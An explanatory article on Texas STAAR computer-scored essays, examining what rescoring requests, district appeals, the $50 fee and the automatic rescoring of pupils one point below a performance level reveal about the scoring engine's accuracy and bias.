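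Neither side can work out the scoring engine's error rate from the rescoring results. Fewer than 0.5% of all written answers in reading changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), but nobody rescored the vast majority. Districts choose tests whose scores they expect to rise. Dallas asked for a rescore of about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% of the scores rose, as the advocacy group Raise Your Hand Texas reports in *Across the Lawn* (2025). Of the more than 5,000 tests Dallas submitted in all, only about a third received higher scores, according to The Austin Chronicle.

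The random sample is a better guide to whether the engine is too harsh. In spring 2024, people gave the third-grade essays in the sample an average of 3.47 out of 10, and the engine gave them 3.38. This doesn't settle the argument about Dallas, which concerned a later test, and the averages can be close even when many pupils' scores are wrong.

People had also given 42% of the scores that rose after rescoring in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of all answers. This may be because people get the answers that are hardest to score. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he did not see the rescoring results as decisive evidence against the engine. He worries more that people will stop checking over time.

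Appeals can still matter a great deal because Texas grades its schools partly on these tests and can take over districts that do badly. After Arlington's district appealed, six schools moved up a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. Districts also sued over computer scoring and changes to the rating system, but a state appeals court sided with the Texas Education Agency in July 2025.

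An appeal costs the district $50 if the score does not improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. If every unsuccessful request in spring 2026 led to a charge, districts paid about $2.6 million, or roughly $190 for each score that rose. The fee discourages pointless requests, but a pupil's chance of a second look then depends on the district's budget and on whether its staff know about the process. Appeals are also unlikely to catch scores that are too high, because nobody has a reason to contest them.

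Since December 2025, Texas has had a person rescore a pupil's essay, without waiting for a request, if the pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law requires this only from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This selects the essays where a single mark matters most, whatever the scoring engine's confidence, and districts no longer have to pay or know the rescoring rules to have them checked.

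The automatic check covers only pupils just below a boundary, so it can correct a score that wrongly kept a pupil from passing but not one that wrongly let a pupil pass. Over many pupils, this pushes results upwards even if the engine is equally likely to err in either direction. Rescoring the essays just above each boundary too would remove most of that bias, but it would perhaps double the cost, and some pupils would lose a pass they had been about to receive.
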